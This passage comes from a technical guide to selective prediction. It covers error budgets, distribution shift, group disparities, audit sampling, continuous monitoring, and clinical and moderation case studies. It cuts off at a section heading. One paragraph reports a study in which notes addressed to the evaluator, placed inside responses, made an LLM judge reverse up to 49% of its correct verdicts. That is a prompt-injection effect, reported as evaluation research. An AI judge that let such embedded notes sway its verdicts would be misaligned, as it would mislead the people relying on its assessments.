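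Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, uses a test that catches both failures. Among the accepted outputs, accuracy must reach a set level, such as 95%, for every predicted label and also for every true class. A selector that withholds everything passes automatically, so of two selectors that pass, the one that withholds less is better. The endoscopy classifier from the first section gives roughly these results on its most confident quarter, per 10,000 images:

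| | Labeled healthy | Labeled diseased | Accuracy by true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,587 | 24 | 98.5% |
| Diseased | 346 | 543 | 61.1% |
| Accuracy by predicted label | 82.1% | 95.8% | |

A doctor could rely on the label "diseased", but not on "healthy".

Schmaltz designed a selector to pass this test. It replaces the softmax function with

p_i = (2 + q)^(d · z_i) / Σ_j (2 + q)^(d · z_j),

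where z_i is the logit for label i. To find q, the method goes through the training examples from the nearest outward and counts them until it reaches one that the model misclassified or that has a different label from the new prediction. The factor d falls from 1 to 0 as the input gets farther from the training data. An input farther away than any calibration example has d = 0 and gets the same probability for every label. The method then looks for a region of high q and high probability in which the calibration data support a threshold of at least 95% for every class. If there is no such region, the selector accepts nothing.

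The test needs enough accepted outputs in each group. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy in a group is above 95%, the tester needs at least 59 accepted outputs from it, even if all of them are correct. For a rare disease, collecting that many may take many thousands of test cases.

A class can also pass an accuracy check when the selector withholds nearly all of its cases. Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025), in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, simulated 50,000 cases, about 5,000 of them from a rarer class. When coverage fell below 35%, one of their methods accepted fewer than 50 cases from the rarer class. Another method avoided this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted label, so that it accepted the same share of outputs for each. A class-by-class report should therefore give coverage for each true class next to its accuracy,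 so that a hospital can see whether its selector sends nearly all diseased patients to a radiologist.

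## When the budget stops holding

The guarantee on a threshold no longer holds when the scores of new errors are distributed differently from those in the calibration set, which can happen when the inputs or the classifier change. A selector can also meet its budget overall but exceed it for one group of people, and a second model may fail to catch the errors the selector accepts.

### Changed inputs

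Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on small photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruptions, and on a cancer-detection data set whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. As the inputs differed more from the training data, accuracy on the accepted outputs fell further below the oracle ceiling. The classifiers assigned high confidence to many of their new errors, so withholding low-confidence outputs removed fewer of them.

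A false-positive budget can stop holding in deployment even after a large retrospective test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, and the system found more cancers than the first human reader. When the system then ran at 12 sites without influencing care, the new mammograms differed enough that its threshold for flagging mammograms needed recalibrating. A selector's threshold depends on the same scores, so it could need recalibrating too.

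*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes errors on familiar inputs, errors on inputs that look different but have a familiar label, and errors on inputs whose true label is missing from the classifier's list. The classifier gets every input of the last kind wrong. Suppose a diagnostic classifier makes 200 errors on 1,000 patients, and its selector accepts 490 outputs, including 16 of the errors, for a false-positive rate of 8%. Then 50 patients arrive with a disease that is not on the list, and the selector accepts the classifier's labels for 15 of them. It has now accepted 31 of 250 errors, or 12.4%. Coverage only falls from 49% to 48%, so a dashboard that tracks coverage would barely change.

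Liang and colleagues propose confidence scores based on the margins between raw logits, which ranked outputs more reliably than softmax scores under moderate shifts. They leave the choice of threshold to future work. Even with a better ranking, the old threshold can be wrong for the new inputs.

Operators can sometimes correct a threshold without new labels. If the share of a hospital's films taken on portable machines doubles and nothing else changes, the hospital can give the portable films in its calibration set more weight. This works only if the hospital knows what has changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when inputs and labels may shift together in any way, unlabeled inputs can reveal that the data look different but cannot certify new thresholds for each class, which requires labeled examples from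 the place of use.

People may also change inputs on purpose. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested Jev and 13 similar decision models as judges of which of two responses is better. When the worse response included a note addressed to the evaluator, one model reversed 49% of its correct verdicts and another reversed none. These reversals cannot be detected with a calibration set that lacks such notes.

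### A threshold set on 78 examples

Some failures that seem to come from changed inputs are caused by a small calibration sample. Subramanian used decision models as the first stage of a cascade that sent low-confidence verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5, and chose the lowest threshold that kept the cascade's accuracy on a development set within one point of Opus's. As in the JEV-as-a-Judge experiments, this limits the accuracy lost relative to a stronger model, not the false-positive rate.

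On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the cascade that began with the small model Kev-4B escalated 16% of test items and was 17 points less accurate than Opus. With Jev as the first stage, the cascade escalated nothing. Subramanian attributes this to the 78-item development set happening to be easier than the test set. One item out of 78 is 1.3 points, so the one-point tolerance allowed no net loss on the development set. A poor threshold could still pass if the cascade did well on a few items by chance, and choosing the lowest threshold that passed made picking such a threshold more likely.

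Thresholds fitted on other benchmarks escalated anywhere from 33% to 100% of items, which was a warning sign. A user with only one data set can look for the same problem by splitting it at random several times and refitting the threshold each time. If the threshold varies widely between splits, the sample is too small.

Subramanian recommends labeling a few hundred items from the data the system will run on. A classifier with 80% accuracy makes about 60 errors on 300 items. With a 10% false-positive budget and at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, the Neyman–Pearson threshold could accept only one of those errors, so a few hundred labels are enough for a safe threshold but not for high coverage. The frozen thresholds did work on LLMBar, which tests whether judges recognize the response that follows an instruction. There, the cascade with Jev escalated 10% of items and was 90.7% accurate, compared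 with 91.7% for Opus alone.

### A new version of the model

A more accurate classifier's remaining errors are often harder to detect, as noted earlier, so an upgrade can break the budget. Suppose a hospital replaces its model and keeps the selector's threshold:

| Per 1,000 films | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 16 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 16% |
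| Correct outputs accepted | 472 of 800 | 612 of 900 |
| Selective risk | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The new model fixed 96 of the 180 errors that the selector used to withhold, but only 4 of the 20 that it used to accept. The hospital is better off by every measure except the false-positive rate. If the hospital chose its budget by weighing errors against withheld outputs, it can reasonably allow a higher rate now that errors are rarer, but a supplier that promised its customers a 10% rate is no longer meeting it.

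An update can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) followed language models through four post-training recipes, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, the AUROC of the confidence scores differed by less than 0.02 between the two stages. The later models' scores were therefore higher but ranked answers about as well as before.

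Suppose an update multiplies a two-label classifier's logits by 1.3. An output that used to score 0.906 now scores 0.95, so a threshold of 0.95 now also accepts outputs that used to score between 0.906 and 0.95. The predicted labels and the ranking of outputs by score haven't changed, but the false-positive rate has gone up. Choosing a new threshold solves this problem completely.

The operator can catch such changes before release by running both versions on the same unlabeled inputs and comparing coverage at the old threshold. Any difference must come from the model. The operator can then score the stored calibration set with the new version, which requires only computation because the true labels are still valid. However, a better model will make fewer errors on the set and may leave too few to calibrate on. The developer must also keep the set out of the new model's training data.

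These checks require a fixed model version, which hosted services do not always offer. Even without an update, scores can vary between calls. Subramanian sent the same requests twice to five hosted decision models. One returned identical probabilities both times, while d1-ultra's probabilities changed by 0.039 on average and by up to 0.111. An output near the threshold may therefore be accepted on one call and rejected on the next.

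### Groups that the selector serves badly

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines how withholding more predictions affects different groups. One of its tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no drain, many of whom are still untreated.

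Jones and colleagues defined groups by combining the true label with a misleading feature such as the drain. They trained standard networks on five data sets and used the softmax score as the selector:

| Data set | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy on the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in photos | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Background | Rose and fell |
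| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Support device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as coverage fell. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. A Stanford AI Lab article by the same team adds that, on the three data sets with mixed results, the worst group gained at most 10 percentage points before coverage became too low for reliable estimates. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

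Jones and colleagues also compared each selector with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong outputs but draws them at random from all groups. This gives every group the same true-positive and false-positive rates. The real selectors did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group, so that group must have had a higher false-positive rate than average, a lower true-positive rate, or both.

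The explanation uses the margin of an output, which is its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A selector with threshold τ accepts correct outputs with margins of at least τ and wrong ones with margins of −τ or less. If F is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, accuracy on its accepted outputs is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Jones and colleagues call a distribution left-log-concave if the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave everywhere below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. They proved that if a group's margins are symmetric and left-log-concave, a stricter threshold steadily raises accuracy when the group starts at 50% or above and steadily lowers it when the group starts below 50%. The less common outputs, whether wrong or correct, lie in the far tail of the distribution, so a stricter threshold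 rejects a larger share of them.

Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy, all outputs | 93% | 69% | 31% |
| Accuracy, accepted outputs | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| Coverage | 70% | 38% | 38% |
| True-positive rate | 74% | 45% | 22% |
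| False-positive rate | 9% | 22% | 45% |

Group C resembles the worst group in CelebA, where the model was wrong more than half the time and stricter thresholds lowered its accuracy further. Group B gains accuracy, but its false-positive rate is more than twice that of group A. If 99% of inputs came from group A and 1% from group B, the overall rate would be 9.8%, so the selector would meet a 10% budget.

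The theorem does not cover Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. In both, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, but its margins were skewed toward confident errors, and its accuracy both rose and fell.

The networks in these experiments are old, but a 2026 language model showed a similar gap between English and Urdu in the XNLI results from the first section.

### Rare classes

A selector can also abstain on one class far more often than on another. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, measured this on loan data where 6.7% of borrowers later ran into financial distress. With the ordinary confidence score and a target coverage of 75%, only 2.1% of accepted borrowers were in the distressed class. By these figures, the selector accepted about 24% of the distressed borrowers and 79% of the others.

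Accuracy on the accepted cases was 98.0%, but calling every accepted borrower safe would have been right 97.9% of the time. The ordinary score is low when the estimated probability of distress is near 50%. Where distress is rare, the riskiest borrowers the model can identify have probabilities of 30% or 40%, so the selector withholds them as uncertain.

Pugnana and Ruggieri instead use the ranking of the two classes to choose which band of probabilities to withhold. With their method, 6.7% of accepted borrowers were in the distressed class, and the model ranked accepted borrowers by risk much better. But accuracy was 93.9%, about the same as with almost no selection. The selector therefore accepted roughly three quarters of the wrong outputs, compared with about a quarter for the ordinary score. The method suits a lender who wants to rank applicants well, but it would exceed any usual false-positive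 budget.

Whether frequent withholding harms the rare class depends on what happens to the withheld cases. A patient whose X-ray goes to a radiologist may be safer than one who gets an automatic report, but an applicant whose loan decision takes an extra three weeks has a reasonable complaint.

### What separate thresholds cost

One remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each group. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested this for an algorithm that flags suspicious mammograms from three kinds of machine. Setting a threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the algorithm would still have sent at least twice as many cases to the doctors' review conference as the current screening program does.

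Each threshold needs its own wrong outputs to calibrate on. For a 10% budget and an 80% accurate classifier, a single threshold needs about 145 labels. If there are ten groups and the user wants at most a 5% chance that any of them exceeds the budget, each group needs 51 wrong outputs, which takes about 2,550 labels across all ten groups. A group with 95% accuracy needs about 1,020 labels, while one with 60% accuracy needs about 130.

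Separate thresholds also lower coverage for the groups that are already worse off. Group B in the example above would meet a 10% budget at 22% coverage, down from 38%. Group C could meet it at 8% coverage, but 91% of its accepted outputs would be wrong, so the system should not answer for that group.

The selector must also know the group at the time of use, and hospitals may not record whether a film shows a chest drain. Jones and colleagues tested group DRO, an alternative that needs group labels only in training. It trains the network to lower its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This gave the groups similar accuracy at full coverage, and stricter thresholds then helped the worst group nearly as much as random selection across groups would have. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

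Separate thresholds are worth the extra labeling when a few large groups have clearly different false-positive rates and the system records which group each input belongs to. Small groups need a safe default. For example, the code from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) returns no answer for a type of question that has no threshold of its own.

### Errors that models share

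A second model might be an inexpensive way to catch the errors that a selector accepts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how often this would work by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged the same 5,003 items, such as whether an essay deserved a certain grade for grammar, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human ratings.

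Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded criteria. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. The models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. Asking the language models to reason longer or using more expensive ones changed the figure for Jev by less than two percentage points.

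Some of these errors may be defensible answers. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But the models also repeated errors on items where all the raters agreed.

Escalation does not help with these errors, because a selector never escalates what it accepts. It also added little accuracy overall. When Jev answered first and passed doubtful items to one of the inexpensive models, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. But on seven of the nine data sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

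An automated audit can also miss a broken budget if the model that labels it shares the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors and the selector accepts 20 of them, a false-positive rate of 10%. The language model labeling the audit finds only one of the 20 accepted errors, because it makes the same mistake on the other 19, but it finds 90 of the 180 withheld errors. The audit's estimate of the false-positive rate is then 1 out of 91, or about 1%.

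A user can spot the danger by checking whether model judges agree with one another more than they agree with people. They did on all seven sets of graded criteria. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

People therefore need to label at least a sample of the most confident accepted outputs. Giving the checker new information may also help more than adding another model. When Subramanian supplied reference answers written by GPT-5.6, Jev's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on JudgeBench, whose questions have checkable answers, but fell from 81.7% to 75.4% on RewardBench 2.

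### Auditing both piles

Many operators check only the outputs they accept. If they find 41 errors in a random sample of 1,000 accepted outputs, selective risk is about 4.1%. They cannot estimate the false-positive rate from this sample, because that rate divides the accepted errors by all errors, including those among withheld outputs. If there are 200 errors among the accepted outputs, the rate is 10% when there are 1,800 among the withheld outputs and 50% when there are 200.

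An audit of the false-positive rate has to sample from both piles:

1. Record every output's label, score, model version and group, including the outputs that the selector withholds.
2. Draw a random sample from each pile.
3. Have people label the samples without seeing the classifier's answers.
4. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the size of its pile.
5. Divide the estimated number of accepted errors by the estimated number of all errors.

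For a service with 10,000 outputs a month, the result might look like this:

| | Accepted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the month | 4,900 | 5,100 |
| Outputs labeled | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs in the sample | 41 | 106 |
| Estimated wrong outputs in the pile | 201 | 1,802 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 201 / 2,003, or 10.0%. If φ is that rate, p_a and p_w are the error rates in the two samples, and m_a and m_w are the sample sizes, the standard error is approximately

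φ(1 − φ) · √[(1 − p_a) / (m_a · p_a) + (1 − p_w) / (m_w · p_w)].

The standard error here is 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%. The accepted pile needs the larger sample because errors are rarer there. A single random sample from all 10,000 outputs would need about 1,900 labels for the same precision, compared with 1,300 in this design. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many labels.

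If a hospital's radiologists read every withheld film, the hospital already has labels for those films and needs only about 800 labels from the accepted ones. This works only if the hospital has kept the classifier's label for each withheld film and the radiologists decide before seeing that label. An estimate for one group needs a sample of similar size from that group alone.

### Checking the rate continuously

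An operator who audits the false-positive rate every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets, which lets the operator check after every label.

To detect when the false-positive rate exceeds a 10% budget, the operator could label a random sample of all outputs and keep a score that starts at 1. Each error that the selector accepted doubles the score, and each error that it withheld multiplies the score by 8/9. If the true rate is 10%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can raise an alarm at 20. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm takes about 70 labeled errors on average, or about 350 labeled outputs from a classifier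 with 80% accuracy.

This alarm is slower after a long good period. After 100 errors at a rate of 8%, the stake is typically about 0.005, and a later jump to 20% would take nearly 190 errors to detect. Starting a new stake each month keeps the alarm fast, but the 5% chance of a false alarm then applies to each month separately.

When the alarm goes off, the operator can raise the threshold immediately, because raising it never increases the number of accepted errors. The new threshold may withhold far too much, but it gives the operator time to label recent outputs and recalibrate.

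## Using selective prediction where errors are costly

The false-positive rate describes only the outputs that a selector accepts. Patients and users are also affected by reviewers' errors on withheld cases and by any delay while those cases wait. A hospital considering a selector has to count these errors and delays too.

### Errors and work across the whole system

Take 10,000 cases, a classifier with 80% accuracy, and the selector from the section on budgets, which has a false-positive rate of 10% and accepts 59% of correct outputs. It accepts about 4,890 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and sends about 5,110 cases to reviewers. Suppose that reviewers who see every case err on 5% of them. The total then depends on how often they err on the withheld cases:

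| | Cases people read | Errors accepted | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers alone | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Selector, reviewers err on 5% of withheld cases | 5,110 | 200 | 255 | 455 |
| Selector, reviewers err on 8% | 5,110 | 200 | 409 | 609 |
| Selector, reviewers err on 10% | 5,110 | 200 | 511 | 711 |

All three selector rows show fewer errors than the classifier alone, but a hospital that already has reviewers should compare them with the 500 errors those reviewers would make if they handled every case. Withheld cases are often harder for people too. If reviewers err on 8% of withheld cases, about 91 of their 500 errors would fall on the 4,890 accepted cases, a rate of 1.9%. The classifier errs on 4.1% of those accepted cases, so automating them adds about 109 errors.

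In the 10% row, the reviewers make 511 errors on the withheld cases, more than they made on all 10,000. The difficulty of the withheld cases alone can't explain this, so the reviewers in that row must also have become worse, perhaps because they now see hard cases all day.

A selector lowers total errors only when its selective risk is below the reviewers' error rate on the accepted cases, assuming reviewers do equally well on the withheld cases with or without it. Few hospitals know how often their reviewers would err on the accepted cases. They can estimate this by having reviewers read a sample of those cases without seeing the classifier's labels, then comparing the reviewers' answers and the labels with later diagnoses.

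Chow's rule needs a similar change, since it treats the cost of withholding as constant. If a review costs c and the reviewer errs on input x with probability h(x), withholding costs c + h(x) · C_e on average. Accepting is then cheaper when

1 − η(x) ≤ c / C_e + h(x).

An X-ray that baffles everyone may not be worth escalating, however low the classifier's confidence.

### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

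When software reports only normal films, missed disease is the costly error, because a radiologist reads every film that the software does not clear.

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 was retrospective. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a test on 1,529 patients of ChestLink, a commercial tool that reports normal films without a radiologist. The tool flagged 99.1% of abnormal films, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' reports. But according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*, it could safely automate reporting for only 7.8% of all films, or about 28% of the normal ones.

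*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, a 2024 study by Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues, fixed a tool's sensitivity and measured how many normal films it could clear. This works like a false-positive budget, except that it limits the share of abnormal films cleared instead of the share of the model's errors accepted. Of the 1,961 films, 1,231 were abnormal:

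| Sensitivity | Abnormal films cleared | Normal films cleared | Share of all films cleared | Share of cleared films that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 | 18% | 3.5% |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 | 21% | 6.0% |

Lowering the tool's sensitivity from 99% to 98% clears 41 more normal films and about 12 more abnormal ones, so nearly a quarter of the additional reports would be wrong. The tool's misses were also more serious than the radiologists'. When its sensitivity matched the radiologists' 87.2%, the tool missed critical findings in 2.2% of abnormal films, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists.

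Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe a later, much larger prospective test in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. A commercial tool ran silently for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites. It had a sensitivity of 97% and labeled 12,422 of 63,083 films (20%) as normal. The radiologists' reports disagreed on about 750 of these. The team attributed 412 of the disagreements to software that had misread the reports, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among the rest.

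The published miss rate of 0.05% is those 31 films divided by all 63,083. Among the films that would have gone out unread, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. Counting every remaining disagreement as an error would raise that rate to about 2.7%, so a hospital has to decide which errors matter before it sets a maximum error rate.

A selector can also withhold individual findings instead of whole films. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, trained a network to look for several conditions and to abstain on any condition where the entropy of its prediction was too high. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, a news item on what appears to be the journal version, reports that withholding 30% of answers raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 for four conditions. The summary of the team's code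 on Ecosyste.ms gives the gain as 0.04 to 0.09. This test fixed the share of answers withheld, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it weights missed disease and false alarms equally.

The 70% coverage applies to each condition separately. If abstentions are independent across the four conditions, 24% of films get all four answers, and a radiologist still has to open the other 76%.

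### Mammograms that go to radiologists when the model is unsure

In 2022 Leibig and colleagues tested "decision referral" on past German screening data. Their system classified the clearly normal and clearly suspicious mammograms and referred the rest to a radiologist, and it did better than the model or a radiologist alone. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that the comparison used one reader, although German screening normally uses two. In 2023 a Google system called CoDoC learned from past cases when to use a model's score and when to defer to clinicians. On UK mammograms it had the same rate of missed cancers as double reading, with 25% fewer false positives.

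*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites where a decision-referral tool was in live use. The tool tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, at a cutoff fixed in advance. Radiologists still read those exams and found cancer in 45 of the women, or one in about 5,800. The researchers estimate that if nobody had read them, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) 15% lower. These counts exclude cancers that surfaced after screening. Radiologists also chose when to use the tool, and some of the researchers work for its maker, Vara.

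*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot. All 31,301 women had standard double reading, and the team also tested a strategy in which nobody read the exams that an AI tool rated low-risk and two radiologists read the rest with the tool's help. The strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 30 more cancers. The share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate met the trial's noninferiority test, but the published abstract reports that it did not.

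The extra cancers must come from the tool's help on the remaining exams, or from radiologists reading those more carefully, because clearing an exam without reading it can't add a detection. The direct risk of not reading exams shows up in the cancers that only standard reading found. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, 91% of which only one of the two standard readers had caught. ScreenPoint, which makes the tool, compares this with 54 cancers missed without it. The difference is 43, but the detection rates imply only about 30.

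In a Dutch study, Verboom and colleagues (2025) let a model decide on its own whether to recall some women, so an accepted error could be a missed cancer or a needless recall. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the data covered 41,469 past exams with 332 screen-detected cancers. Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the exams, and detection and recall stayed close to those of double reading. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study, a researcher says "We're not there yet" but predicts that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram.

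MASAI has the strongest study design. According to ecancer, this Swedish trial randomized more than 100,000 women. One radiologist read each low-risk exam, and two read each high-risk exam. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers appear between screening rounds, so they include missed cancers that detection rates don't count. Because at least one radiologist read every exam, the trial supports using fewer readers but not removing them entirely.

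| Study | Design | What the team fixed | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Retrospective | Sensitivity | Missed disease |
| Storey and colleagues | Prospective, silent | The tool's setting | Missed disease |
| Aperstein and colleagues | Retrospective | Coverage | Both equally |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Live, not randomized | Cutoff for "normal" | Missed cancer |
| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | Prospective, paired | Low-risk category | Missed cancer, with a separate test of recall |
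| Verboom and colleagues | Retrospective | Cutoff for uncertainty | Missed cancer or needless recall |
| MASAI | Randomized | Risk categories | Missed cancer |

None of these studies fixed the selector's false-positive rate. Clinicians usually think in terms of missed disease, and if a single limit covered all errors, a hospital could meet it by catching false alarms while accepting too many missed cancers.

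### Escalation in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They trained a selector on the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and two flags the model can raise, one for unclear evidence and one for an unclear rule. They chose the threshold with the lowest estimated cost rather than fixing the false-positive rate. They estimated that the reviewer's time for one review costs about 0.64 times as much as the business the company expects to lose from an undetected error.

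On about 900 test items with gpt-4o-mini, which made 135 errors, they report these costs:

| | Items reviewed | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every output | 0 | $127 |
| Largest softmax probability | 339 | $138 |
| Trained selector | 148 | $38 |

The $38 can't be what the company would pay. If 135 errors cost $127, one error costs about $0.94 and one review about $0.60. Even a perfect selector, which sends only the 135 errors to reviewers, would cost $81. The published formula subtracts the cost of each error that reviewers catch, although the total already excludes those errors.

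Adding the cost of reviews to the cost of accepted errors gives a different result. The 148 reviews cost about $89. Judging by the published figures, the selector still accepted 35 to 40 errors, a false-positive rate of 26% to 30%, and these cost about $35. The total is about $125, almost the same as the cost of trusting every output. The trained selector is still much better than the softmax score, whose 339 reviews alone cost $204.

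Escalation saves so little here because a review costs nearly two thirds as much as an error. By Chow's rule, escalating a case therefore saves money only when the model is more likely than not to be wrong. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, using the same selector would cost about $310, compared with $810 for accepting every model output. The study's error cost includes lost customers but not harm to people who see a violent video or lose a legitimate post. The study also assumes that reviewers are always right.

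*Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* uses very different weights: 2 for a missed tumor, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.15 for a withheld image. With accurate probabilities, those weights would justify calling an image benign only if the chance of a tumor is 7.5% or less. Many clinicians would probably object to treating a missed tumor as only twice as bad as a false alarm.

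### Reviewers who trust the model too much or too little

A selector withholds labels that are unusually likely to be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, 1,800 of the 5,110 withheld labels (35%) are wrong. Suppose reviewers with a 5% error rate of their own see those labels, and follow the model in one in ten of the cases where they would otherwise have corrected its error. That adds about 170 errors, raising the total from 455 to about 625. Reviewers should therefore decide each withheld case before they see the model's label.

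Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a late-2026 conference study of a related safeguard. Manisha Bahl and colleagues gave radiologists a three-zone guide that told them when to rely on a positive AI result, when to rely on a negative one, and when to use their own judgment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with the guide, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. But a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared showed cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, and readers may behave differently when nearly every exam is normal.

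The German study shows a possible sign of overreliance. Among exams that the tool tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group, where nobody saw the tag. There were only 45 cancers in total, so the difference could be due to chance. Recall from these exams was no lower in the AI group, and radiologists may have chosen to open easier exams with the tool.

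Reviewers can also overrule a model when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two readers with a model, using past exams from 50,000 women. Pairs of human readers then settled the disputed cases, a step called arbitration. The model or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, but only 8.8% remained flagged after arbitration. The readers overruled the model on 93 women it had rightly flagged. Their doubts were partly justified, because the model had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was on record.

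One way around this is to act on a positive finding from either the radiologist or the model. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a retrospective study of 130,838 mammograms, tested several ways to settle uncertain cases. Combining positive findings from both gave an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 83.0% for radiologists without AI. This rule suits screening where a missed cancer is much worse than a recall, provided that the clinic can handle the additional tests.

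### Limits on review capacity

A false-positive budget determines how many cases go to reviewers, even if there are too few reviewers to read them. If the reviewers in the example can handle only 4,000 of the 10,000 cases, the selector has to accept the other 6,000. With the same score, its false-positive rate rises to about 17% and it accepts about 340 errors. Even if reviewers err on only 5% of the cases they read, the total is about 540 errors, compared with 500 when reviewers read every case. A hospital with too few reviewers can let cases wait or exceed its false-positive budget, and it should decide which before cases start to build up.

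Counting cases also overstates the time saved, because easy cases take less time to read. In the German study's AI group, the tool tagged 59% of exams as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others, so removing the tagged exams would save about 46% of reading time. The saving could be larger if the tag itself made radiologists read those exams faster.

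Selective prediction can also add work elsewhere. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the model halved the number of ordinary reads, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one center and 22% at the other. The team still estimated a 40% saving in reading time across both. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) combined live use and simulation for 10,889 women in Scotland. Its main workflow would cut human reads by 31% if one person settled each disputed case, but by only 19% if three did. The simulations assume that people read equally well whatever their workload.

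### Who answers for an accepted error

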